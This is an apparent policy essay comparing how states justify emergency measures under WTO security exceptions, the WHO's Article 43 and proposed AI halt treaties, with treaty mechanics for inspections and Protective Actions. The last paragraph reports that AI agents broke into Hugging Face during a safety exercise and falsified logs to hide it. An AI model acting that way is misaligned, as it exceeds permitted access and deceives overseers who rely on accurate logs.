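Russia explained very little. At first it referred only to an emergency that arose in 2014, and Ukraine protested that it could not tell which one. At the second hearing, Russia posed a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour suffers unrest, loses control of its border and imposes sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched the facts, Russia's representative cited a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east. The panel called Russia's account "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war. It might not have accepted the same account in a milder crisis.

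The plausibility test was also easy to pass. Ukraine argued that the 2016 measures were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that they were an immediate response to the agreement, but considered this only part of the explanation because Ukraine's turn towards the European Union was closely connected to the breakdown in its relations with Russia. A government that acts partly for security and partly for commercial gain can usually show some connection with an emergency.

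Russia therefore won. Ukraine had also objected that Russia never notified other members of the measures, which a 1982 decision by the GATT's members called for, but the objection did not affect the outcome. The case took more than two and a half years from complaint to report, and nothing obliged Russia to lift its restrictions in the meantime.

### Security claims that failed

Later panels used a similar approach and were less lenient. The next case concerned Saudi Arabia, which had cut off relations with Qatar in June 2017. Qatar complained that a pirate broadcaster was copying the sports channels of beIN, a Qatari company, and that Saudi Arabia would not prosecute the pirates or let beIN hire Saudi lawyers. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property has a security clause with the same wording as Article XXI.

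In June 2020 the panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency and that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client could plausibly serve Saudi security, since Saudi Arabia was trying to end all dealings with Qatar. But it found no connection between that aim and leaving the pirates unpunished, which also harmed companies from other countries, so Saudi Arabia had failed to justify that measure despite the real emergency.

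The United States lost at an earlier step. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that imports threatened its national security by weakening domestic industry. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought separate complaints. According to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, the panels found in December 2022 that the United States had not acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations, and recommended that it bring the tariffs into line with its obligations. Too much steel on the world market was an economic problem, and its effect on relations between states did not come close to that of war.

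Twelve days later, the United States lost another case, this time to Hong Kong. The WTO case *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022) concerned an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China". The United States cited China's suppression of political freedoms in the territory. The panel accepted that relations had become tense, but found that they were not tense enough to be an emergency.

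The steel tariffs resemble a halt claim made for competitive advantage. The panels that rejected them did not have to decide what American officials believed, because Article XXI sets a condition that outsiders can check. If it had let members act whenever they considered their security at risk, the panels could have examined only whether the United States acted in good faith.

### The American objection and the missing appeal court

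The United States maintained throughout that no panel may review such claims. As a third party in the Russian case, it accepted that the panel had jurisdiction in a formal sense but called the dispute "non-justiciable" because, in its view, judges have no legal criteria for assessing what a state considers necessary for its security. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* argues that the text does not support this reading. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the drafting history, because in 1947 the American delegate assured Australia that the rules on consultations and disputes would cover the security exceptions too.

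The American objection is stronger politically than grammatically. A government that believes its security is at stake will probably not back down because three trade specialists disagree, and each ruling it ignores weakens the WTO. Review may also be less necessary than it seems. The panel in the Russian case found that most earlier uses of the emergency provision involved armed conflict or acute international crisis. Governments had apparently shown restraint for decades before any WTO panel tested their reasons. However, a government that wanted to protect an industry could often use other GATT provisions, such as those on import surges, so the record may overstate that restraint.

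The WTO also has nobody to settle the disagreement. Its Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, and it still had no members in 2026. A panel report takes effect only when the WTO's members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can stop the report from taking effect by appealing. Miranda and Sanchez's *Chronicle of a Crisis Foretold* calls this "legal limbo". The United States appealed all the 2022 rulings in January 2023. In June 2025 it doubled its steel and aluminium tariffs to 50 per cent for most countries.

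*If I were an Appellate Body* (2023), a blog post about those rulings, links the American stance to a wider loss of faith in WTO dispute settlement. Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. Governments have also made more use of security arguments. According to the WTO's monitoring report of late 2025, new tariffs and other measures on imports covered trade worth $2,640 billion, or 11.1 per cent of world imports, more than four times as much as in the previous period. Some governments justified their measures on grounds of national and economic security. The lack of an appeal court removed one possible check on this surge, though it did not cause it.

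*The National Security Exception at the WTO* finds that no panel has explicitly defined how a state's right to withhold information affects review of its security claim, so it remains unclear how far a state may use secrecy to avoid explaining itself. An AI treaty that gave outsiders power of review would have to settle this, because the evidence in a dispute would often come from spying or from a company's confidential tests. One option is to let the state making the claim keep its sources secret but require it to rely on evidence that others can check.

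### A breach of the duty to give reasons, without consequences

WTO panels ask whether a government's reasons are good enough. In *Djibouti v. France*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided what follows if a government gives none. The two countries had agreed in 1986 to help each other with criminal investigations. Article 2 of their convention allowed a state to refuse if it considered that helping was likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Article 17 required it to give reasons for any refusal.

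In November 2004 Djibouti asked for the French file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead there in 1995. In January 2005 the French justice ministry wrote that it had asked for a copy to be sent by the end of February. But the decision was up to an investigating judge, who refused on 8 February because the file contained material from the French intelligence services. Djibouti did not receive her reasons. In June the French ambassador wrote only that France was "not in a position to comply with this request".

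In the ICJ's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), France said it had sent an earlier letter citing Article 2, but it could not prove this. The judges held that citing the article would not have been enough anyway, and that France owed "some brief further explanation". They reasoned that an explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other state change its request to avoid the problem. Djibouti, for example, might have asked for the file without the secret pages.

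The Court could still examine the refusal itself, because a state must use even a self-judging clause in good faith. It accepted the French judge's reasons, although she had not explained why France could not send part of the file. France explained this only in its arguments to the Court, saying that information from some 25 intelligence notes appeared throughout the file. Although the treaty required France to give reasons, Djibouti first saw the judge's reasons in July 2007, more than two years after the refusal, because France had to file a written defence in the lawsuit.

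The judges found unanimously that France had broken Article 17, but the refusal remained valid. They treated the duty to give reasons as separate from the right to refuse because the convention did not make one depend on the other. According to the ICJ's press release on the judgment, the Court declined to order France to hand over the file, even with pages removed, and considered its finding of a breach sufficient satisfaction for Djibouti.

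Drafters could avoid this result by stating that a halt claim has no effect until the claimant gives its grounds. The penalty would then apply without a court ruling. But a true and urgent claim could fail because of a defect in the paperwork, and the accused state would have a strong incentive to look for one. A milder rule would let the claimant correct the defect within a few days while a standstill remained in force.

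### Comments on draft product rules

WTO members exchange reasons far more often over routine matters such as labels, electrical safety and energy use. If a member's draft product regulation departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) requires the member to notify the others while it can still change the draft. The member must state the draft's purpose, allow reasonable time for written comments, discuss them on request and take them into account. The TBT Committee, where all members meet, recommends a comment period of at least 60 days.

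Members sent roughly 4,000 notifications a year in the early 2020s. Governments pass them on to the businesses that would have to follow the rules. The Philippine trade department (DTI), in *World Trade Organization (WTO) Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Latest Notifications* (2026), listed 28 notifications and asked exporters to comment through a national office. In a notice included in ChemSpain's *Obstaculos Tecnicos al Comercio TBT Junio 2025* (2025), the United States asked for foreign comments by 30 June 2025 on one of its own drafts and promised to pass them to the Department of Energy and place them on the public docket. Members can later compare the draft with the result, because notifying governments often also circulate the final text. The WTO's *Energy Conservation Program* (2025), for example, gives the final version of an American test procedure for air conditioners and heat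 pumps.

If comments do not settle a problem, a member can raise it in the committee as a "specific trade concern". According to the WTO's summary of its monitoring report, the committee discussed 201 of these concerns in about a year, and 11 of them were persistent. In the parallel committee on food safety and animal and plant health, the same report counts a concern as persistent once members have discussed it at least 16 times.

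Many concerns take more than one meeting. In June 2025 members raised 78 concerns, 20 of them new, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members spotlight transparency and development in discussions on standards and regulations* (2025). At a later meeting they raised 70, 18 of them new, as Business and Maritime West Africa reported. About three-quarters of the concerns at each meeting had come up before.

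Evidence on how often these discussions change a regulation is weaker. The WTO says that members "often" resolve concerns without litigation, and the United States reported one such success with Malaysia over alcoholic drinks. The best overall figure is from a different body, the Council for Trade in Goods, where members reported that nearly half of the concerns raised since 1995 had been partly or fully resolved, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns* (2025). That figure may overstate the effect of the discussions, because a partial resolution may be minor and a government may drop a rule for domestic reasons. It may also understate the effect, because members may not report every success. This evidence doesn't cover drafts that governments changed after written comments alone, before anyone raised a concern.

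Even if the true rate is well below half, it is still better than the record in the security cases. Consultation did not bring Russia into compliance with the INF Treaty, and the request for an explanation in February 2022 did not lead Russia to withdraw its troops.

### Why product rules are easier to discuss

Low stakes are part of the explanation. A ministry loses little by changing a labelling rule after foreign comments, and officials can often resolve a complaint by extending a transition period or accepting another test method, without admitting a breach. The concerns that the United States and the Soviet Union settled in the 1970s were similarly easy to fix.

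Repeated dealings also help. The same delegates usually meet three times a year, and a government that complains about a neighbour's rule on tyres may have to defend its own rule on energy drinks at the same session. If it ignores other governments' reasonable comments, they can ignore its comments later. Rivals in an AI race may expect a single decisive contest and so care less about their reputation for listening.

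Members also see a draft before the government adopts it, before officials have publicly committed to a final rule and before companies have rebuilt their production lines. Everyone can read the text, so the discussion can start from agreed facts. By contrast, the United States and Russia spent years disagreeing over whether a missile existed and how far it could fly.

These explanations are hard to separate, because product rules have all three advantages and arms disputes usually have none. The record is also skewed because governments bring the committee the problems they think they can solve. The TBT record therefore does not show that a 60-day comment period would have the same effect on a halt claim. It better supports using notice and comment in quiet periods for the technical parts of a halt treaty, such as the tests for a capability trigger or the method for counting computing power.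 Governments could then debate a test before they knew whose model would fail it.

The TBT Agreement lets a member skip the advance notice and comment period when it faces urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security. The member must still notify the others immediately after it adopts the rule, describe the urgent problem and accept comments. So in the cases that most resemble an AI emergency, even this system requires an explanation only after the government has acted.

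## Explaining travel restrictions to the World Health Organization

International health law lets a government impose a travel ban during an epidemic and explain it afterwards, just as trade rules do for urgent product regulations. The International Health Regulations, which date in their present form from 2005, bind nearly 200 states. Under them, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) may declare a public health emergency of international concern and recommend how states should respond. WHO recommended against general travel bans in the 2009 influenza pandemic, the 2014 Ebola outbreak and the first weeks of COVID-19. These recommendations are not binding, but Article 43 requires a state that goes further to explain why.

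### What Article 43 requires

Article 43 covers "additional health measures", which are mostly measures stricter than WHO has recommended. A state may take one if it gives the same or greater protection than WHO's advice would. The measure must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect health well enough. The state must base its decision on scientific principles, any specific WHO guidance and the available evidence of a health risk. If that evidence is insufficient, it may rely on whatever information is available.

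Exceeding WHO's advice does not in itself break the Regulations. A state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions for doing so, but WHO has no power to rule on the question, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both states agree.

The duty to explain applies to measures that interfere significantly with international traffic. This generally means refusing entry or departure to travellers or goods, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. Four steps follow:

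1. The state informs WHO of the measure and its health rationale within 48 hours of implementing it, unless WHO has already recommended the measure. It also provides the relevant scientific information.
2. WHO shares this with the other states and may ask the state to reconsider.
3. Any state that the measure affects may request consultations to clarify the science and look for a solution that both sides can accept.
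4. The state reviews the measure within three months, taking WHO's advice into account.

None of these steps delays the measure, and the state may refuse WHO's request. Advance warning of a travel restriction can defeat its purpose. In March 2020 the United States announced that it would bar most travellers from Europe two days later. Americans hurried home and queued for hours in packed airports, where they could infect one another. The law on urgent countermeasures does not require advance notice, for a similar reason.

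### Counting restrictions and reports

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO advised against trade and travel barriers because it thought they would not stop the disease from spreading. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, counted 47 states that imposed them anyway. She compiled her own data on government responses and used logistic regression, which estimates how much a factor changes the odds of an outcome. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, reported that close to 25 per cent of states defied WHO's advice in each of the 2009 pandemic and the Ebola outbreak.

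*Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) gives the most detailed count of states' Ebola travel restrictions. In March and April 2015, Rhymer and Speare searched the web for each state's rules on travellers from the affected countries. They looked first for official government pages, then for travel and news sites, and wrote to embassies when the results were missing or contradictory. They found usable information on 187 of 196 states, about two-thirds of it mainly from government websites.

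They found that 58 states, or 31 per cent, had exceeded or disregarded WHO's recommendations. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Eight demanded a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and one kept out citizens of the affected countries but admitted other foreigners who had worked there. Bans were common in Africa and the Americas, but in WHO's European region only Romania had one.

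The true number of states that imposed restrictions at some point was probably higher. Rhymer and Speare collected their data about seven months after WHO declared the emergency, when Ebola was in decline and some governments had already relaxed their rules. They also recorded what governments announced and did not check what border officials did.

The clearest figure on how many governments reported their travel restrictions to WHO comes from its situation report of 7 February 2020, eight days after it declared COVID-19 an emergency. WHO knew of 72 states with restrictions from official reports, public statements and the media, but only 23 of them (32 per cent) had officially reported the restrictions. A few of the others may still have been within the 48 hours allowed for reporting. By 27 February, 38 states had reported. By late April, every destination tracked by the UN's tourism agency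 had some restriction, so few governments were still in a position to object to anyone else's.

There is even less evidence on the quality of the reasons. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* criticizes states for imposing COVID-19 travel bans by reflex, "without offering public health justifications". This criticism is too sweeping if 23 governments had reported by early February, although a report made on time could still contain a poor rationale.

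There is also no good figure for how many governments changed course when WHO asked them to. The states that relaxed their Ebola rules by spring 2015 did so as cases were falling, which would have been reason enough without a request. The record therefore supports a firm conclusion only about the first step, explaining restrictions to WHO. In early 2020, most of the states WHO knew had restrictions had not explained them, even late.

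### Why governments did not report

Lack of time cannot be the main reason governments fail to explain travel restrictions to WHO. A government that can draft a border order in a day can usually send WHO a one-page explanation within the next two days, and the duty to explain does not delay the restriction.

One explanation is that governments imposed their travel bans to satisfy voters. Worsnop argues that leaders impose travel barriers so that the public cannot accuse them of doing nothing, and that governments with the most to gain politically are the most likely to do so. A leader with this motive has either no health rationale to send WHO or one that WHO would criticize.

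The officials who deal with WHO may also have little influence over the decision to restrict travel. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) describes a meeting in Oman on 3 February 2020. Seif Al-Abri, the health ministry's head of disease surveillance, told a civil aviation committee that WHO advised against travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China. He apologized to his contacts at WHO but said that such decisions were for national governments. A duty to explain restrictions to WHO in writing falls on officials like him, who may have argued against them.

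Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025), in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, argue that WHO guidance against travel bans often fails to reach the public unless an opposition party publicizes it. An opposition party that also wants the border closed will not publicize it.

Governments face no formal penalty for ignoring Article 43. WHO has said that peer pressure and public knowledge are the best incentives to comply, and has warned of a "tarnished international image". Rhymer and Speare conclude that many governments were not deterred. Peer pressure was bound to be weak once dozens of states had done the same thing. A government may even do better by staying silent, because WHO can question a measure that is reported but may never notice an unreported one in a small country.

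Some governments denied that their measures were bans. In October 2014 Australia stopped assessing visa applications from citizens of Ebola-affected countries, and it later extended its restrictions to other foreigners who had been there. It said this was not a travel ban. Russia and Belarus made a similar argument in 2022, when they disputed that their troop movements fell under the rules they were asked to follow. Article 43 makes this defence harder to make because it defines interference by its effect on the traveller.

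The standard itself is harder to apply. In *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks*, Habibi and colleagues (2020) accept that states may take additional measures as an exercise of their sovereignty, but they took 68 pages to clarify one provision. A health ministry with no lawyers to spare might not know whether its measure was lawful. That could make it hesitate to report the measure, though it would not excuse a failure to report.

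Finally, some governments doubted that WHO's advice was right, and they were sometimes justified.

### When a ban against WHO's advice may have been right

The case against travel bans was fairly strong for Ebola. People with Ebola are infectious only once they have symptoms. The affected countries could therefore screen departing travellers for fever, as WHO recommended, and health services elsewhere could isolate the few cases that got through. *Ebola*, a review written during the outbreak, reports only 35 cases outside the main area of transmission by March 2015, compared with more than 24,000 within it.

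The restrictions also hurt the countries that were fighting the disease. Many airlines stopped flying there despite WHO's advice, and flights into Liberia fell from 27 a week to six. According to the same review, this and other travel restrictions delayed medical supplies and health experts. Such bans can make every country less safe if governments learn from them to hide the next outbreak. Worsnop's second article adds that WHO's declaration of an emergency may provoke barriers, because it draws attention to the danger without increasing the consequences of ignoring WHO's advice. An AI company or government might likewise hide a worrying test result if it expected immediate sanctions for disclosing it.

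However, *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, a 2014 modelling study, finds that the restrictions lowered the risk of importing the disease. The low number of exported cases does not refute this, since the restrictions may have helped keep it low. A country with few hospitals might reasonably accept some disruption to avoid even one case. But a government that counts only its own risk will close its border too readily, because other countries bear most of the harm from the closure.

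The case for early restrictions was stronger with COVID-19. People can spread the virus before they have symptoms, or without ever having any, so screening for fever misses many infected travellers. Few governments could be sure of this in early February 2020, but Article 43 allows them to act on the information they have when the evidence is insufficient.

WHO later accepted part of this argument. Its travel advice of 29 February 2020 still opposed restrictions in general, but said they might be justified at the beginning of an outbreak if they gave countries even a few days to prepare. WHO added that restrictions had to be proportionate, short and regularly reconsidered. By then, many governments had already had travel restrictions in place for four weeks.

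Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that year that the travel quarantine of Wuhan, where the outbreak began, delayed the epidemic in mainland China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases carried to other countries by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February. In their model, a 90 per cent cut in travel to and from mainland China had only a modest effect on the epidemic unless people also reduced transmission within their communities by at least half.

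An early ban could give a government time, and its value depended on how the government used that time. New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March 2020 and went into lockdown a week later. By the end of the year, it had about 25 deaths from COVID-19 in a population of five million. But New Zealand is a remote island country that closed its border while it had few cases, and much of its success came from the lockdown. Many other countries closed their borders and still had severe epidemics.

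*International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre* is more critical of border closures in general, noting that in many past outbreaks they went against the scientific evidence of the time and distracted governments from more effective measures. The same criticism applies to the medical certificates that Afghanistan required in 2015. Ebola can take 21 days to cause symptoms, and a test may miss it until the third day of illness, so a traveller with a valid certificate could still fall ill weeks later.

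Even a government that was right to close its border had no good reason to keep its reasoning from WHO. If it believed that people without symptoms were spreading the disease, other governments needed to know, and its report could have helped correct advice based on earlier diseases. A halt treaty could face a similar problem if its technical body set tests for one generation of AI models and those tests failed to detect a danger in the next. A state that acted against that body's advice might be right, and its evidence would then be more useful to the other parties than its compliance.

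WHO also needs a way to judge decisions that governments make before the science is clear. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* proposes assessing procedure as well as substance. A government could show compliance by using an agreed decision tool, stating the values behind its choice and applying the tool again as the outbreak developed. This would protect a cautious government that turned out to be wrong, though it could also protect a careless one that followed the steps only as a formality.

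Repeating the exercise matters because a measure can outlive its justification. New Zealand did not fully reopen until the middle of 2022, long after gaining a few days' head start could have been the reason for its restrictions. Article 43 addresses this with a three-month review, but the state reviews its own measure, and the measure continues if the state does nothing. An AI treaty could reverse that default by letting a state take certain urgent measures at once but having them lapse after a few weeks unless the state publishes reasons for renewing them.

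### The amendments in force since September 2025

WHO's members adopted amendments to the Regulations in June 2024, which took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Some governments had wanted to limit the discretion that Article 43 gives states, but the negotiators made only a small change to its procedure. An affected state may now request consultations through the director-general, who may help the two sides reach a solution. What they tell each other stays confidential unless they agree otherwise. Confidentiality may make governments more candid, but it also prevents other states from judging whether the explanation was adequate.

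The basic duty has not changed. A January 2026 summary, Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, still lists the 48-hour report and the health rationale. A state that sends neither still faces no penalty.

The amendments also created a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee of states to support implementation. The United States and the European Union had wanted a body with more power over compliance, but this one exists to help states co-operate and learn from one another. Its draft terms of reference refer to "collaboration and peer-learning approaches". Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, objected that these terms would weaken states' oversight of how the Regulations are carried out and of WHO's own staff. The committee's first meeting was due to open on 31 August 2026. Such a committee could still publish a list of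 which states had reported and which had not.

Eleven states had rejected the amendments by the time they took effect. Seven (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) did so because their parliaments or other domestic bodies had not yet approved the text, and these states were expected to withdraw their rejections after approval. The other four were Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States. Barnett's *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*, a newsletter article hostile to the reforms, reports that New Zealand rejected the amendments later, in March 2026. The country's foreign minister, Winston Peters, said that decisions about New Zealanders' health should come from Wellington, not Geneva.

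The US health secretary, Robert Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also objected that the amendments could interfere with the country's right to make its own health policy, as reported in Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025). WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the text was clear about sovereignty and that WHO could not order lockdowns or similar measures. Article 43 supports him on travel, since it leaves the decision with the state and requires the state only to explain it afterwards. Rejecting the amendments does not remove that duty, because the older version of the Regulations also contains it.

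## Notice, clarification and published reasons in proposed AI agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) presents a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would give an accused government five days to answer a concern, in the hope that the other side will wait for the answer before acting. By comparison, the International Health Regulations give a government 48 hours to explain a travel ban it has already imposed. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that campaigns against building AI much smarter than people. No government has adopted the draft, and they call its numbers best guesses.

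### A limit on computing power

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side's inspectors could refuse without giving reasons. Smaller runs would need no permission.

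Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore has no capability trigger. Its nearest equivalent is a power to pause a declared training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Applying the draft's procedures to a halt claim extends them beyond what the text covers.

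The Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff under a director-general, has the power to pause. An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

### From a concern to an inspection

Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another's compliance or about an ambiguous situation by notifying the other party, the Council and the director-general. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the concerned party may take it to the Council, which can ask the Technical Body for documents or hold closed technical sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions,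 or recommend enforcement action.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Article XI draws, allows up to ten days for a clarification. Scher and colleagues cut this to five because of "how quickly digital developments can propagate", and thought even that might be too long. They hope that a process measured in hours and days will be fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they resort to sabotage or force. But the deadlines apply only to the accused party's answers, not to the Council's ruling.

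Article X covers challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site based on "credible information". The Council must approve each one by consensus, and the host state must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the accused party and the requesting party. No party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

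Removing all the chips from a large data centre would take more than a day, so an inspection could usually confirm that the hardware was there. But an operator could easily delete a model in that time, or copy it to another site over a network, and vehicle checks would not catch this. The procedure is therefore better suited to a limit on computing power than to a capability trigger.

### A halt claim, hour by hour

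Suppose the two governments had added a capability trigger to the draft, based on month-long software tasks. China believes an American company has a model that meets the trigger, and sends its notice at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

| Time | Step | What the United States could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 0 (Monday, 9 a.m.) | China notifies the United States, the Council and the director-general. | Let the company continue training |
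| Hour 36 (Tuesday, 9 p.m.) | The United States must acknowledge the notice. | Confirm receipt and nothing more |
| Hour 120 (Saturday, 9 a.m.) | The United States must provide clarification. | Deny the claim in general terms |
| Hour 120 or later | China asks the Council to adjudicate and to approve an inspection. | Withhold consent |
| Hour 144 (Sunday, 9 a.m.) at the latest, if the Council approves at hour 120 | Inspectors enter the site. | Reject the proposed inspectors beforehand |
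| No deadline | The Council rules on the claim. | Block an adverse ruling |

The draft does not specify whether the five days run from the notice or from the acknowledgement. If they run from the acknowledgement, the clarification would be due on Sunday at 9 p.m. China could also save time by requesting an inspection on Monday morning, because Article X does not require it to wait for the clarification. If the United States agreed at once, inspectors could enter by Tuesday morning.

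Training could continue throughout, since the draft doesn't require a standstill. A government that discovers a run above the computing limits must halt it, but a government that denies the accusation could say it had found no such run. The Technical Body could order a pause if it was already monitoring the run, but the United States could veto the order.

If China was mistaken, the United States could probably end the dispute within the week. The Technical Body may test models from declared runs on its own premises, so it could set the model a sample of month-long tasks and report the results to both governments without giving China the model. An American government confident of the result would have good reason to agree, although it might still refuse in order to protect the company's secrets. If China was right, the United States could stop the process on Saturday by withholding its consent,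 leaving China with a general denial, no inspection and no date for a ruling.

### Why a council of two cannot settle a dispute between its members

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this deadlock by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The same rule would not help a two-member council. If the accused member has a vote, it can block the inspection or the ruling, and if it doesn't, the claimant alone judges its own claim. The draft allows its Council to admit more members, but each would also have a veto.

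Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China this veto because no AI agreement can work without both of them, and a council that could overrule either one might never be created. This is a strong argument for a veto over permanent changes to the treaty, but a weaker one for a veto over inspecting a suspected site.

Another part of the draft suggests a possible remedy. If inaction poses a security risk, the director-general may change the computing limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A similar power over disputed training runs would create a 30-day standstill without anyone having to decide who was right. A false claim would delay the accused party by a month at most. Rivals might repeatedly make claims to slow each other down, so the power would need an annual limit, like the one on inspections. The power would also put the director-general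 under heavy pressure, though the Council could remove a director-general only if both members agreed.

### Protective Actions before the procedure ends

Article XII covers enforcement actions, called Protective Actions. They include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take one when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Article XII does not name anyone to assess the evidence beforehand, so in practice the acting state judges it. The draft also presumes that unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the acting state does not have to prove intent.

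Protective Actions are meant as a last resort, after milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The list does not mention a request for clarification under Article XI, and it does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", an exception as loose as the one for special urgency in the Vienna Convention. In the example, China could sabotage the data centre on Monday morning without first sending a notice and still argue that it had complied.

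The acting state must publish a Protective Action Statement that explains the protective purpose, identifies the activities and equipment under attack, states the conditions for stopping, and promises to stop once they are met. The stopping conditions and the promise make the statement better than most letters to the Security Council about self-defence. If a government announces that its attacks will end once inspectors have sealed a particular cluster of chips, the target knows how to end them and other states can see whether the attacker keeps its promise.

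But the statement need not contain the "credible evidence", so outsiders could judge whether the target fitted the stated purpose, but not whether the claim behind it was true. The acting state may also delay publication until "as soon as security permits", and it decides when that is. It might never publish a statement about covert sabotage. The draft bases Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, so a state that used force could have to report to the Security Council well before it had to give its treaty partners a statement.

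The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but a member can block an adverse finding about its own conduct. The parties have promised not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions, but the target of a strike would be unlikely to keep that promise if it thought the claim used to justify the strike was false. The review could not settle whether the claim was true.

Scher and colleagues would write these powers into the treaty because they think an explicit threat deters cheating better than an implied one, and because they think explicit conditions make the powers harder to abuse. They accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. The second reason is weaker, because the conditions depend on the acting state's own judgement when it is most likely to be wrong. A government already inclined to strike could cite Article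 XII as permission. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring the acting state to show its evidence to a few technically capable states before it acts, or within days afterwards if secrecy is essential.

### Twelve months' notice or four

Article XV is a supreme-interests clause that lets a state withdraw after giving the Technical Body 12 months' notice. Unlike a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it does not have to explain which events led to its decision.

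The year's notice is mainly for disarming the departing state, which must give up or disable its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under supervision so that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. Other states may still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. A government that wanted to resume large training runs would gain nothing by giving notice, because it would lose its chips first. It would do better to cheat or leave without warning. The clause suits a state that dislikes the inspections or the expense but does not want to train large models.

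Finke (2026) proposes four months' notice in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper on how a limit on training compute should end. Finke assumes that China and the NATO states have signed, that some weaker states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. The agreement would last five years while a new organization worked out conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties had not agreed on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

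The four-month notice period is based on the time it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, a state outside the agreement has bought enough chips to match the signatories' largest permitted training run and is starting to build. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider was ready. Finke warns that construction could become faster. Close monitoring of other states' chips would also change the calculation, and if every capable state had signed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

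The two proposals' notice periods differ in length because they protect different states. A long period gives the remaining parties time to make sure the departing state is harmless, while a short one lets the departing state respond sooner to a new rival.

Finke's proposal ties withdrawal to extraordinary events but sets aside what should happen if other parties reject the departing state's reasons. It also contains no consultation steps. Neither proposal's withdrawal clause covers suspension, so a state that accused another of a breach might try to use the general law of treaties to free itself from its obligations much sooner than it could by withdrawing.

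### The US–China incident channel

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to their agreement, in which secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs come before any limits. The United States and China have made a tentative start on communication channels but have not agreed to announce training runs.

In an earlier attempt, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they announced no agreement and held no second round before President Biden left office. Biden and Xi Jinping did endorse one principle that November, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

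Interest revived in 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. In New York, the weekend before Xi visited Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a notification system. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, it could cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and actions by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack.

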